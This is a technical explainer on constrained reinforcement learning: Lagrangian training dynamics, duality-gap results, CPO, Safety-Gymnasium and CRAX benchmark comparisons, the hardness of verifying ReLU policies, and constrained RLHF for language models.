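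Take the earlier choice between a slow action, which earns 1 without risk, and a fast one, which earns 2 but causes a disaster with probability 0.1. The limit is 0.05. Going fast earns 1 more and incurs a penalty of $0.1\lambda$, so it is the better choice if $\lambda$ is below 10 and the worse one if $\lambda$ is above 10. If $\lambda$ starts at 9.5 and $\eta$ is 20, training goes as follows:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Best policy at this price | Probability of disaster | Change in $\lambda$ |
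|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | always fast | 0.1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10.5 | always slow | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 9.5 | always fast | 0.1 | +1 |
| 4 | 10.5 | always slow | 0 | −1 |

The agent earns an average of 1.5 over the rounds, with an average disaster probability of 0.05. The best policy, which chooses each action half the time, gives the same values, but the agent doesn't use that policy in any round. If training stops after an odd round, the final policy has twice the permitted risk.

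A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost oscillates around the limit instead of jumping. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) attributes this to the falling multiplier $\lambda$, which lets reward dominate again as soon as the policy is within the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) dampens the oscillation by also making $\lambda$ respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further refinement reduced violations by up to 74 per cent in the paper's own tests.

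### The zero duality gap

If a policy meets the limit, its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best safe reward, whatever $\lambda$ is. In the example, this bound is 2 at $\lambda=0$, 1.5 at $\lambda=10$ and 2 at $\lambda=20$. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best safe reward. Here both are 1.5, so the gap is zero.

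Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for every constrained MDP with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy stays strictly within every limit (*Slater's condition*). The result holds even when states and actions are continuous. The proof uses the same fact as the linear program for a known model, that the midpoint of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. This makes the best reward a concave function of the limit, so each further relaxation of the same size adds no more reward than the one before.

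The gap can reappear if the designer changes the problem. If the policy cannot randomise, the best safe reward in the example is 1, while the lowest upper bound is still 1.5. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with an uncertain transition probability, where the policy must meet the limit in the worst case. In that example, the gap is zero only if there is no uncertainty.

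Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to networks that can imitate every policy closely. If the total difference in action probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$ in each state, the lowest upper bound falls short of the best safe reward by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lambda^{*}B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This version is for a single limit. $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and cost of one step, and $\lambda^*$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With $B_0=B=1$, $\lambda^*=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 11, while the total reward can't exceed 100. A network that is almost perfect in each state can therefore still have a noticeable loss over a long run.

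### Why the trained network can miss the limit

A zero duality gap means that the best multiplier gives the right value, but training at that multiplier may still produce the wrong policy. At $\lambda=10$ in the example, always fast, always slow and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian, so maximizing it doesn't favor the mixture that earns the most within the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in an agent that moves between a base and two sites. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return. Tossing a coin at every decision is optimal. Suppose instead that the agent maximises a reward of 1 for being at the base and a multiplier for being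 at each site. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays at that site forever, and if both are below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good. Such ties are common, because an MDP without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas a constrained one often needs a randomised policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that stopping training at an arbitrary step doesn't, in general, give a nearly optimal policy. A designer could save the policies from all rounds and choose among them at random, but storing every version of a neural network is impractical. They instead give the network the multipliers as an extra input and keep updating the multipliers after training. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the required share of time for each region over 200,000 steps. The method suits requirements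 about long-run averages, but later updates can't make up for a fatal crash.

Step 2, finding the best policy for a given $\lambda$, is another problem. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm gets close to the global maximum, but the problem isn't convex in the network's weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that training a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, is complete for a complexity class that contains NP. So the multiplier is easy to find only if one ignores the difficulty of training.

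The network may also be unable to represent the required policy. Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions. If an obstacle is straight ahead, such a network can't assign half the probability to passing it on each side without also assigning some to hitting it.

### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017, tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, its idealised version moves to the policy that solves

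$$\text{maximise } V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le d,\quad D(\pi_k,\pi)\le\kappa .$$

Here $D$ measures how much the action probabilities change, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the *trust region*, within which data from the old policy can be used to predict the new policy's results. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the CPO update reduces cost as much as possible, regardless of reward. In practice, CPO estimates costs from samples and approximates the constraints, so an update can still exceed the limit. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark, found that CPO-type methods kept rewards high but compromised safety, particularly in high-dimensional tasks.

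Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, show that CPO can also be too cautious when the limit is zero. In their example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a state where one action is safe and another can incur a cost. While the policy still sometimes takes the costly action, visiting this state more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of visiting it. If this probability starts at 0.5, the agent never earns more than half the best reward. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. With exact updates and finitely many states, this method converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost. For the approximate updates used with neural networks, they prove only local improvement.

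### Results at a cost limit of 25

Many comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same limit on similar tasks and found that most algorithms struggled to stay consistently safe because their costs oscillated near the limit.

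In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster successor with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Robots incur costs for actions such as touching hazards or exceeding a speed limit. They trained each method for 500 million steps, with ten repetitions, and counted a policy as safe on a task if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. The last two columns of the table give results for the hardest version of Point Goal, in which a robot moves between goals among hazards. Most of the methods are based on PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a cost limit.

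| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks safe at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 25%, 12%, 0% | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 88%, 100%, 100% | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| PPO-PID | damped multiplier | 100%, 50%, 88% | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| P3O | penalty that grows during violations | 62%, 75%, 75% | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 75%, 88%, 88% | 63.6 | 26.6 |
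| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 75%, 62%, 38% | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| PPO-Sauté | remaining budget added to the state | 38%, 25%, 12% | 52.7 | 191.0 |

The percentages exaggerate some differences. PPO-PID missed the limit on four tasks at level 2, but by at most 1.5. A policy can also count as safe because it does almost nothing. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without using certain legs, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. At level 1, even PPO met the limit on two tasks, so the constraint made little difference there.

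The rewards depend heavily on tuning. On another task, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. PPO-Sauté was especially sensitive. On the easiest version of Point Goal, changing its budget setting cut the cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and the reward from 36.9 to −0.6. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the cost limit for PPO-Lagrangian, tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than loosening it to 35 increased it, which fits the concave curve in the duality proof.

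A method's final cost doesn't show how far it exceeded the budget during training. On a running task for a humanoid robot, P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, within the budget of 25, but its average excess over that budget during training was more than 25. All four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined in this way had noticeable violations on two of the navigation tasks. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but may damage a real robot.

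A policy can also meet an average-cost limit while some of its runs go far over it. In a *Saute RL* test in which a simulated car drives to a goal, CPO had an average cost of 16.8 and a Lagrangian method 16.7. Both would count as safe at a limit of 25, but at least one in ten of each method's runs had a cost above 50. These figures come from data collected during training. The paper's own method had an average cost of 0.22 in that test, but its results in CRAX were very different.

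Safe learning was even harder from camera images than from sensor readings. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a cost limit. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than with sensor readings and met the limit less reliably.

### Checking a trained network

A designer might hope to regain a guarantee by training the policy without restrictions and checking it afterward. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) describes the usual check. The designer selects a region of states and the actions that are safe there, and a verifier searches the region for a state where the network chooses any other action. For instance, a boat near a coastline on its left should never turn left.

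Most verifiers handle ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A reduction from 3SAT shows why the check is hard. Suppose a car brakes whenever its network's output is at least 0.5. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable of a formula, and its output is

$$N(x)=\sum_i\big(x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big)+\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\ell_{j1}-\ell_{j2}-\ell_{j3}\big).$$

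Here $\ell_{j1}$, $\ell_{j2}$ and $\ell_{j3}$ are the literals of clause $j$, with $x_i$ standing for a variable and $1-x_i$ for its negation. A term in the first sum is zero only if its input is 0 or 1, and a term in the second is then zero only if its clause has a true literal. A satisfying assignment therefore gives an output of 0, and the car doesn't brake. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 always leaves some clause without a true literal, and the terms for that clause and its variables add up to at least 1. The car then brakes on every input. Deciding whether the network can fail to brake is therefore NP-hard, even with a single layer of ReLU units and a wide margin between the two cases.

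The problem is also in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives a certificate that records whether each unit's weighted sum is negative. Once these signs are fixed, all the conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input if one exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete with at most four units per layer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof that verification can be PSPACE-complete for networks run in the limited-precision arithmetic of real computers.

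A network with 300 ReLU units has $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$, but a verifier can rule out many of them together. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the verifier Reluplex proved properties of 45 networks of this size from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. By comparison, the image-processing part of the CRAX networks has about 10,500 ReLU units. The CRAX networks for sensor readings have only 128 units in their hidden layers, but these units use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so a verifier for ReLU networks can't check them directly.

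Policies with internal memory are harder to verify. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that turn these recurrent networks into finite models scale exponentially with memory size, which restricts the methods to small networks.

### Environments with too many states

Proving that a network takes the right action throughout a region doesn't show how likely a whole run is to end in disaster. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) therefore separates checks of single steps from checks over many steps. Computing the risk of a whole run takes one equation per state, and a system with 60 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{18}$ states.

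A program that describes how an environment's variables change may take only a page. Deciding whether the environment ever reaches a bad state is PSPACE-complete, even if nothing is random and the policy is fixed. Verifiers can sometimes exploit regularities in the environment to avoid listing all its states, but no known method is fast in every case.

Sampling remains possible with any number of states, but it gives weaker evidence. If 128 test episodes pass without a disaster, they rule out only risks above about 2.3 per cent per episode, with 95 per cent confidence.

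### Average harm in language models

Developers of language models use the same constrained objective. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to earn high scores from it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a separate *cost model* for harmfulness. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is safer and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It learns to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the training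 problem is

$$\text{maximise }\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d .$$

The second term keeps the language model $\pi$ close to an earlier version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a multiplier, using a moving average of the cost model's scores to estimate the expected cost.

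The constraint applies to the average of a learned score, not to each answer. If four answers score −2 and a fifth scores 5, the average is −0.6, which meets a limit of 0 although one answer in five is harmful. The cost model can also give a harmful answer a low score, and the constraint does not detect this error. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a limit on the cost of individual outputs and relaxes it to a limit on the expected cost, because that problem is easier to solve.

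Some later methods simplify the training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* notes that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it has to train three models. SafeDPO (2025) trains the language model by supervised learning instead, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Other methods change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires a safety guarantee to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method, LARA, trades reward off against cost while the language model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.
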